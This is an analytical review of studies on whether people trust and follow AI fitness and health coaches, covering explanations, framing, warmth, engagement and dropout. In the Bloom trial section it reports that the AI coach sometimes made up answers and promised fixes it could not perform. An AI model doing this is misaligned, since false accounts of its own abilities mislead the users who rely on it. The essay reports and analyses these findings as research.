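Explanations don't always persuade people. In the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, explaining how the AI reached its predictions did not robustly increase trust. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which people kept rejecting predictions from a model much more accurate than they were, even though the predictions came with explanations. Someone who distrusts AI may distrust its explanations too.

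### Fitness plans with and without explanations

*Fitness-Based Recommender Systems for Reducing Sedentary Behaviour* (Toyonaga, 2025), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, reports an experiment that tested explanations in a fitness recommender. In a laboratory, 73 people aged 18 to 30 each used one of four systems for generating exercise recommendations.

Two of the systems used conventional machine learning to match exercises to features that users selected from menus. The other two used a language model that considered the person's circumstances and could also write a diet plan. Toyonaga made a plain and an enhanced version of each. The enhanced versions explained their recommendations with charts or written reasoning and used psychological theories of motivation to encourage people. They also had clearer privacy wording and used open-source models.

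The language-model systems scored best on user experience, motivation to exercise and planned exercise. Women who used the enhanced versions gave somewhat higher scores for motivation and planned exercise than women who used the plain ones, but the difference in effect between genders was not statistically significant. The study had about 18 people per system, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

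Even if the enhanced versions had shown a clear benefit, it would have been hard to attribute to the explanations, because the psychological content and the privacy wording changed at the same time. The psychological content was meant to motivate people, so it could make a plan more appealing without helping anyone judge whether the plan was suitable. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give one group only the explanations and another only the psychological content.

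Toyonaga measured planned exercise by asking people, after a 30-to-45-minute session, how many minutes they aimed to exercise each week. People who have just read an encouraging plan may set ambitious goals and not meet them. The study therefore offers some evidence about intentions, but none about compliance or whether explanations helped people reject a bad session.

### Commands, suggestions and choices

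An app can recommend rest with a command ("Rest today"), a suggestion ("I'd rest today, because your shin hurt after your last two runs") or a choice ("You could rest or do some gentle cycling. Which would you prefer?"). Two psychological theories predict that people will respond to these differently.

Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people are more likely to keep doing something if they feel that they chose it, that they can do it and that others care about them. Advice supports the feeling of choice, which the theory calls autonomy, if it gives a reason, acknowledges how the person feels and leaves the decision to them. Pressure, guilt and orders undermine that feeling.

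Reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. They may restore that freedom by ignoring advice or doing the opposite. A runner who reads "You must not run today" might go for a run partly because of the "must not".

Reactance can be mistaken for undertrust. A user may believe that the app is right about her shin and still refuse its advice because she dislikes being told what to do. Her trust would then match the app's accuracy even though her compliance was low. Better evidence of accuracy wouldn't change her behaviour, but softer wording might.

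The theories don't imply that an app should always offer a choice. If it presents "run 12 km", "jog 5 km" and "rest" as equals to someone with a sore shin, it hides the most important information, that one of these could injure her. It could firmly recommend rest and offer a choice among activities that are safe for her, such as cycling or strength work. A command also doesn't have to be harsh, and some users may prefer one because it spares them a decision. For example, a beginner who doesn't know what to do may find one option more useful than three.

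### Gains and losses

Advice to rest can emphasize what a runner gains by resting ("Rest today and you should be running again by Friday") or what she could lose by running ("Run today and you could miss six weeks"). Psychologists call these gain and loss frames. The main studies of framing in exercise promotion predate chatbots, so they tested messages that people had written.

Latimer, Rench and colleagues (2008), in *Promoting participation in physical activity using framed messages*, gave gain-framed, loss-framed or mixed messages to 322 inactive adults who had called an American cancer information service. Two weeks into the study, the gain-framed group had stronger intentions to exercise than the loss-framed group. At nine weeks, the gain-framed group also reported more exercise than either of the other groups.

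Across many health behaviours, it makes little difference whether a message describes the benefits of acting (a gain frame) or the harms of not acting (a loss frame). Gallagher and Updegraff (2012), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, pooled 94 studies and found that gain frames were slightly better at getting people to take up preventive behaviours, including physical activity. The correlation was 0.083. If half of all participants took up the behaviour, that would correspond to about 54% of those who read gain-framed messages and 46% of those who read loss-framed ones. Framing made no clear difference to attitudes or intentions.

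An app that reworded all its advice as gains might therefore get slightly more people to exercise, but nothing suggests that they would become better at spotting bad advice. Rewording can also remove information. If the app replaces "You could miss six weeks" with "You should be running again by Friday," the runner no longer learns how bad the injury might be, which she needs to know to decide whether a run is worth the risk.

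### An adviser that offers three options

In *Selective Trust*, Van Arum, Genç and colleagues (2025) had people discuss their physical activity with MoveAI, an adviser based on GPT-4. They modelled its conversations on shared decision-making, in which a doctor and patient choose a treatment together. MoveAI first asked about the person's routine and any obstacles, then offered options and discussed which would suit the person. The researchers analysed the responses of 184 people, who were asked to chat with MoveAI for at least five minutes, and interviewed 24 of them.

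People trusted MoveAI slightly less than most human professionals and much more than their friends and family:

| Source of advice | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 3.99 |
| Personal sports trainers | 3.64 |
| Dietitians and nutritionists | 3.49 |
| General practitioners | 3.47 |
| MoveAI | 3.41 |
| Close friends | 2.78 |
| Family members | 2.69 |

Van Arum and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between trainers and MoveAI, but they used a stricter threshold than most researchers do. By the usual threshold, participants trusted trainers significantly more. The comparison is also a little uneven, because participants rated human sources in general before they used MoveAI, then rated MoveAI after one short conversation. When rating trainers in general, they may have had both good and bad ones in mind.

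Participants felt that MoveAI respected them (4.02 out of 5) but were less sure that it understood their choices about activity (3.56). Their intention to use a similar tool in future was slightly below the middle of the scale (2.90). People can evidently place a fair amount of trust in a polite adviser without particularly wanting to use it again.

Offering options didn't always make people feel free, perhaps because every option could involve doing more. For example, MoveAI's first set of options might be 10,000 steps a day, short walks during work, or more intense versions of the person's existing workouts. One participant was happy with his routine and wanted to keep it, but MoveAI didn't offer that option. He said in an interview that it "kind of forced me to take an improving action" and asked, "Why should I mix it up?"

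This was partly because the researchers had instructed MoveAI to be "proactive, stern, yet neutral" and to promote step counts. It suggested a step target 94 times in its first round of advice, yet nearly two-thirds of the participants had already been regularly active for more than six months. In 29 conversations, people rejected the first suggestions. Some of them were probably right to, so it would be a mistake to count every refusal as undertrust or reactance.

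Other participants liked how MoveAI adapted. By the second round of advice, the number of step targets had fallen to 16, and it had begun to suggest activities that better fitted people's habits, such as taking the stairs. Seven interviewees said it encouraged them to trust their own feelings. One man with a knee injury enjoyed its repeated reminders to listen to his body, but found it less credible when it recommended regular running anyway. He could spot the mistake because he knew about his knee, but the general reminders didn't make the advice itself any safer.

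Van Arum and colleagues also asked about the trackers people already used. Of the 184 participants, 85 had one that suggested activities. Participants reported low compliance with such suggestions, averaging 2.40 on a scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". This figure is for products other than MoveAI, and it can't show whether people followed too little of the advice, because nobody checked whether the advice was good.

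How people usually make decisions was weakly related to their trust. Those who rely on intuition or decide spontaneously tended to think MoveAI more reliable and competent. Those who rely on other people's guidance rated it as more trustworthy and competent. Those who decide by careful analysis found the process easier to understand. None of these correlations was above 0.25, so decision style accounted for at most about 6% of the variation.

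The published results also report a correlation of exactly 1.00 between intuitive decision-making and how much people liked the process. Scores from two separate questionnaires would not correlate perfectly, so this is almost certainly an error. The researchers may have entered the intuition scores twice, in which case every correlation they report for liking the process is wrong, including the 0.53 for spontaneous decision-making.

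If the weaker correlations are real, people who decide quickly may trust an AI adviser the most and read its reasons the least, which could limit how much explanations help. But the study can't show whether MoveAI's options or its tone affected anyone's trust, because every participant used the same adviser, with no version that gave orders or a single recommendation for comparison.

### Friendly chatbots and false claims

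Two experiments in 2026 compared a friendly chatbot with a plainer one. In one of them, *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 American adults that they were trying out a new AI health assistant, which gave everyone false information. Among other things, it claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to the university news article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

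According to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, everyone saw the same scripted dialogue with the assistant, called Aida. In the more conversational version, Aida greeted people, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing.

People trusted Aida more when it was more conversational, even though its claims were just as false. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, unfeeling and incapable of judgement. The conversational style weakened that assumption but, according to Век, didn't make people think Aida was more accurate or objective. If so, a friendly coaching app could gain users' trust without them ever concluding that its training advice is good.

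Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the information. One group could not check, one saw only a cue about checking, one had to click a button to check before continuing, and one could choose whether to click. The cue alone, which was similar to the disclaimers under most chatbots, made little difference. People who checked found the information less credible and trusted Aida less.

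When checking was optional, 61 of 122 people did it. Those 61 may already have been more suspicious, so the group that had to check provides better evidence that checking itself reduced trust. A good check should also raise trust in correct advice, but everything people could check was false. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same button would have reassured them about correct advice, or whether asking people to verify something makes them doubt it whether or not it's true.

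### Warmth on harder questions

Yazan and colleagues tested the effects of warmth using a chatbot that was right half the time. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, along with the chatbot's answers. Half the participants saw neutrally worded answers, while the rest saw the same answers with emojis and emotional language, an opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

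When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the estimated odds that people would agree with it. A person with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

The estimated effect of warmth on agreement was nearly as large for right answers as for wrong ones. For right answers, it would raise the same 50% chance of agreement to about 66%. Yazan and colleagues stress that only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.030), but the effect for right answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with answers in general, much as the text explanations did for newcomers to AI.

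The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This could happen even if more people accepted its wrong answers, because each question had three wrong options, and people who rejected the chatbot's answer often chose another wrong one.

People rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm version's at 5.66, so the experiment compared a friendly chatbot with a slightly less friendly one. Only seven people mentioned warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust the answers, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

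Earlier studies of friendliness had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues cite one in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse.

Warmth also had no clear effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Visiting more websites didn't clearly improve accuracy, probably in part because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. They had also taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results, so a search could easily seem to confirm them.

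A dieter who searches for a popular nutrition myth faces the same problem, since she may find a dozen websites that repeat it. A runner with a sore shin is better off, because the most useful evidence is often information she has and the app lacks. An app could ask whether anything hurts before it displays the day's run, then show how her answer changed the plan. Unlike an optional button, the question would reach people who never check anything, and it might catch an error that searching would not.

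## From following one recommendation to staying with a programme

A runner can trust her app's advice, mean to follow it and stay at home because it is raining. She can also follow it for a month and then delete the app. Most of the experiments described so far ended with a trust rating or a single decision, usually about something other than exercise. Trials that follow exercisers for weeks or months suggest that an AI coach can hold people's attention without making them noticeably more active. It is much less clear whether wrong advice makes people quit, partly because researchers rarely hear from those who do.

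### Where trust comes in

Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *User Acceptability and Adoption of AI-Generated Lifestyle Intervention Recommendations*, reviewed 21 studies of advice on subjects such as exercise, diet and sleep. They describe a path from perception to intention to enactment. For example, a runner thinks a recommended easy 5 km suits her (perception), decides to run after work (intention), and then either goes or doesn't (enactment). Staying with a programme means repeating these steps several times a week for months, and the review found little evidence about that.

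Trust can matter before an app has recommended anything. Ma and colleagues point out that a system can personalise its advice only if users are willing to disclose sensitive information. A runner who doesn't trust the app with her medical history may leave out last year's stress fracture. The app then writes a worse plan, which gives her a good reason to distrust it.

Trust probably has its most direct effect on intention. In *Can users trust AI doctors?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 224 users of medical chatbots in China. Those who thought the chatbot honest and competent were more willing to follow its advice. Among people who tend to find bodily sensations alarming, willingness was linked more strongly to perceived competence and less strongly to perceived honesty. The survey covered medical rather than fitness advice, and it can't show that trust caused the intention. It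 also didn't track what users then did.

Many of the things that stop people from acting on their intentions have nothing to do with trust. Ma and colleagues list time, money, facilities, illness and family responsibilities. A runner who skips a session because her child is ill shows low compliance, but she isn't undertrusting the app.

Over months, the results of earlier sessions change how much a user trusts the next recommendation. Trust recovers slowly after the app confidently gives wrong advice, and if the user quits, the app has no chance to regain it.

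Some invented numbers show how a gain in trust can shrink along the way. Suppose 80% of users like a recommendation, 70% of those intend to follow it, 60% of those do it once, and half of those are still following the programme three months later. The share who get that far is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 17%

If greater trust raised the second figure from 70% to 80%, the final share would rise to only 19%. A study that stopped measuring at intention would report a much more impressive-sounding rise, from 56% to 64%.

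### What researchers have measured

Most of the 21 studies stopped early. Counting them by the outcomes that Ma and colleagues list for each gives the following totals, with some studies in more than one row:

| What the researchers recorded | Studies |
|---|---|
| Opinions of the advice, such as enjoyment or how well it fitted | 13 |
| Intention to follow the advice or keep using the system | 4 |
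| A choice or an action | 6 |
| Accounts of users' needs and obstacles | 6 |

Of the six studies of choices and actions, two recorded only a choice made during the study, such as accepting a recommendation. The other four looked at whether people carried out the advice, relying largely on people's own accounts. One had 140 people at follow-up, one had 16, one had eight, and the fourth didn't report how many it had.

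*SmartEats*, a diet trial by Liang, Wang and Luo (2025), compared a chatbot that users could customise with one they couldn't. With the customisable version, users could choose the personality of their "nutrition expert" and how it spoke, and could add traits such as a particular training background. Of the 214 participants, 140 answered a later survey about whether they had followed the recommendations. Those who had intended to follow them were more likely to report having done so.

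This is mildly reassuring about studies that measure only intentions. But people like to appear consistent, and those who ignored the advice had less reason to answer a survey about it. The link also doesn't show that customising the chatbot changed what anyone ate.

The 74 people who didn't answer could change the result a great deal. Suppose 98 of the 140 who answered, or 70%, had said they followed the advice. If none of the other 74 had followed it, the true figure would be 98/214, or 46%. If all of them had, it would be 172/214, or 80%.

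A trial by Tragos and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a coaching app. It randomly assigned 69 recreational exercisers to evaluate a fitness recommender based on reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its suggestions according to feedback. Ma and colleagues record the trial's outcome as enjoyment, measured with an eight-item questionnaire. They cite the trial among their evidence that people find recommendations more acceptable when a system adapts and varies them. That may well help people keep exercising, but a runner can enjoy a session that is too hard for her shin.

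Personalisation doesn't always help. Phan and colleagues studied AI meal recommendations with 265 people in Vietnam. Those who found the platform credible and the advice valuable were less sceptical and more willing to engage with it, but whether the advice seemed personal made no clear difference.

Ma and colleagues warn that many studies recruited motivated people who were comfortable with technology, so the results may be too optimistic. Their review excluded systems in which people edit the advice before users see it and systems that only pick advice from a fixed library, so it may not cover some popular apps.

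### More time in the app, similar activity

The best evidence that app use and exercise do not always increase together is a four-week trial of an iPhone app called Bloom. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 Apple Watch owners, most of them not very active, to one of two versions. Both had weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as the user completed the plan. One version also had Beebo, an AI coach in the form of a bee, which helped write the plans, discussed setbacks and wrote the reminders. In the other, users made their plans from menus and received standard reminders.

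| | With the AI coach | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app on day 1 | 428 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Time in the app on day 28 | 146 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Share of planned exercise completed | 87% | 83% |
| Met the 150-minute weekly guideline before the trial | 31% | 41% |
| Met it during the trial | 74% | 71% |

People with the AI coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app overall as people without it. Use fell by about two-thirds among those with the coach and by about nine-tenths among those without it.

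Both groups became more active, walking an average of 1,680 more steps a day than before the trial. The estimated gain was 692 steps smaller with the AI coach, but the margin of error runs from roughly 1,540 fewer steps to 155 more. The share of people who met the weekly guideline rose more with the coach, so which group did better depends on the measure. Jörke and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive and say that detecting a small difference would have taken hundreds of people. The coach may still have affected exercise, but the trial shows that two groups can differ greatly in use without an obvious difference in activity.

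There are hints of a longer-term benefit. Activity seemed to hold up better from week to week in the group with the coach, though this too was inconclusive. Those participants' belief that their activity was good for them also rose more, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.8 in the other group. In interviews, however, people in both groups mostly said that the plans, reminders and garden, which both versions included, kept them going.

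### Why use is a poor substitute for compliance

Time spent in an app is a poor measure of whether people follow its advice. A runner who reads "Rest today" in three seconds and rests will log less time than one who argues with the AI coach for ten minutes and then runs anyway.

Faults can also increase use, because the time users spend dealing with them would count as time in the app. Bloom's participants often asked Beebo why workouts weren't syncing or summaries weren't loading. It frequently had no answer, and sometimes made one up. When its changes to a plan failed, it told users it would fix the problem later, though it had no way to do so.

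Researchers sometimes require participants to use a system and then measure that use. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, participants had to log their meals every day and talk to the chatbot at least five times a week. They also received weekly vouchers. Frequent use under those conditions is weak evidence that participants found the advice worth following.

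The share of a plan that a user completes is a better measure, but an adjustable plan can distort it. Suppose a runner plans 150 minutes of exercise and does 100, a completion rate of 67%. If the coach lets her cut the plan to 110 minutes midweek, her completion rate rises to 91% for the same 100 minutes. Participants with the AI coach edited their plans more often (6.9 times a week, compared with 5.6), so edits may explain some of their slightly higher completion rate. One participant complained that Beebo was "being overprotective" and kept offering to reduce the work.

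Cutting the plan may still have been the right decision, because 100 minutes may be too much if her shin hurts. Neither the original nor the edited completion rate shows that.

### Human and AI workout partners

A six-month trial gives similar reason for caution about measuring how attached people feel to an AI. For *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) recruited 280 students at the University of Lausanne and gave each a goal of 10,000 steps a day. Some exercised alone, some with another student, and the rest with an AI partner called Alex, which looked like either a human or a cyborg. For three months, partners could chat and see each other's progress. The researchers then switched off those features and counted steps for another three months.

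Students paired with Alex rated their bond with their partner at roughly 4.0 to 4.5 out of 7 on a questionnaire, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for students paired with a human. This is partly because Alex always replied and wrote to students who had been silent for a day, while some of the human pairs never spoke.

The stronger bond didn't lead to more walking. The table gives each group's estimated change from its own baseline, on what appears to be a standardised scale of weekly steps:

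| Partner | While the partner was available | In the three months afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Another student | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| AI with a cyborg avatar | −0.21 | +0.10 |
| AI with a human avatar | −0.21 | +0.02 |

Every group walked less from November to January, perhaps because of winter and exams. Compared with their own baselines, students with an AI partner did worse than those who exercised alone. Silacci and colleagues predicted that partners would increase steps more than exercising alone. They list this prediction as partly supported, but these estimates suggest the opposite.

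The drops in walking don't show that Alex discouraged exercise. When the researchers compared the groups' step counts directly, the only clear difference was that students with human partners walked more than those with the cyborg. The statistical model also seems to account for differences between students in how much they usually walk, but not in how much their walking changed, which would make the drops look more certain than they are. The safest conclusion is that students formed a better bond with Alex without walking more.

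### Does wrong advice drive people away?

A runner who no longer believes her app seems likely to stop paying for it, but she may instead stop following its advice and keep it for its other features.

These trials give little direct support for the claim. Here is how many people left each one:

| Trial | Length | Payment | Left | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 4 weeks | $126–250 | 2 of 56 (4%) | None given |
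| Nutrition chatbot | 7 weeks | Weekly vouchers | 6 of 87 (7%) | Mainly lack of time or engagement |
| Workout partners | 6 months | Up to CHF 60 (about $75) | 152 of 280 (54%) | Exams, app bugs, having received part of the payment, no explanation |

None of the reported reasons for leaving is wrong advice, but some students left the longest trial without explaining why, and a few of them may have lost trust in Alex. That trial counted anyone who didn't supply step data for the full six months as having left, so a student who stopped opening the app may have kept walking.

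The two shorter trials are poor tests of whether people stay with a programme, because participants were paid. Someone due more than a hundred dollars will put up with faults that would make a paying customer cancel. Beebo's mistakes evidently annoyed people, and usability ratings fell by 11.6 points out of 100 with the AI coach, compared with 4.7 without it. Yet nobody left after the first week.

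Interviews with 30 of the Lausanne students provide the clearest sign that unsuitable advice can put people off. Some became frustrated or withdrew from conversation when Alex behaved inappropriately, for example by insisting on a walk when they had good reasons not to go. But the researchers chose interviewees partly by their answers to questionnaires during the trial, so they had all taken part for at least some time. Their accounts suggest that bad advice can lead people to talk to a coach less without giving it up altogether.

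There is better evidence of boredom. Bloom's users complained that Beebo repeated itself, and many began giving one-word replies. Boredom could then make the advice worse, because such short replies give the coach less information to work with. If a runner later gets a bad recommendation and quits, boredom and the recommendation have both played a part.

Cost, injury and reached goals are missing from the reported reasons, but that doesn't make them rare among ordinary users. Cost could hardly matter in trials that paid people to take part. The timing of a departure may offer some clues:

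| Reason for leaving | When a runner would probably leave | What might bring her back |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | Soon after she discovers bad advice | Evidence that the advice has improved |
| Boredom | After weeks of declining use | New kinds of sessions |
| Cost | When a free trial ends or a subscription renews | A lower price |
| Injury | As soon as she can't run | Recovery |
| Reached goal | After her race | A new goal |

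This is only a rough guide, and no trial here has tested it. Lost trust and injury are especially hard to tell apart, because one bad recommendation can cause both. If the app tells a runner to do 12 km on an injured shin, she may stop using it because she is angry with it or because she can't run. Whether she returns once the shin has healed would be better evidence of the reason than the date she left.

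### What the people who stay can't show

Studying only the people who keep using an app can hide most of the damage from wrong advice. Suppose 100 runners each trust an app at 8 out of 10, and 40 of them find that it gave them bad advice. Twenty of those 40 drop to 3 and quit. The other 20 keep using the app, and their trust drops only to 7. Among the 60 who saw no error, trust stays at 8, and 15 leave for unrelated reasons.

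A researcher who surveys the remaining 65 people would find an average of 7 among those who saw an error and 8 among the rest. The error would seem to cost one point. In fact, average trust among all 40 people who saw it fell to

(20 × 3 + 20 × 7) / 40 = 5

so it cost three points, and the survey missed two-thirds of the loss.

The bias can also work the other way. If satisfied runners leave after finishing their first 10 km race, those who remain may be less happy with the app than those who left. A company that surveyed only current users would then underestimate how useful its advice had been.

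The same problem affects the step counts reported by Silacci and colleagues, which cover the 128 students who supplied data to the end. If students who disliked Alex stopped opening the app, the results describe people who liked it more than most. To find out, researchers would need to keep measuring people after they leave and ask why they left. They would also need to record whether each person's advice was suitable, which none of these trials reports.

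### When an engaging coach does harm

If a programme is unsuitable, leaving is the right decision, and a coach good at keeping people may do more damage than a dull one. Suppose a plan is too hard for a runner's shin and each session has a 2% chance of injuring her. At four sessions a week, her chance of being injured within four weeks is

1 − 0.98^16 = 28%

If a friendly coach keeps her going for twelve weeks, it rises to 1 − 0.98^48, or 62%.

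None of the trials reports that this happened, but each had features that could encourage it. A participant in the Bloom trial who was recovering from a car accident felt that Beebo gave "the same guidance and encouragement that I get in rehab". Unlike a physiotherapist, Beebo could not examine an injury and had only a conversation and data from a watch. Jörke and colleagues warn that the qualities that made Beebo engaging could lead to attachment and overreliance.

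Alex's step counts were a more direct form of pressure. A language model invented them every hour, with instructions to set a suitable challenge based on the student's own recent steps. One student said that seeing a count below the target prompted them to go out and walk. The researchers don't list pain among the information used to generate the counts, so Alex's count might not have changed if a student had mentioned a sore shin in the chat.

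Silacci and colleagues read all the conversations each week and contacted students when advice looked unsafe. Jörke and colleagues used an AI filter to check Beebo's messages and rewrite any it classified as harmful. In tests on example conversations, the filter caught at least 96% of the harmful replies. But each example was a single question and answer, and a programme can be unsuitable even if each session looks harmless. A filter could pass "Run 12 km" on Monday, Wednesday and Friday even though the three runs together are too much for the runner's shin.
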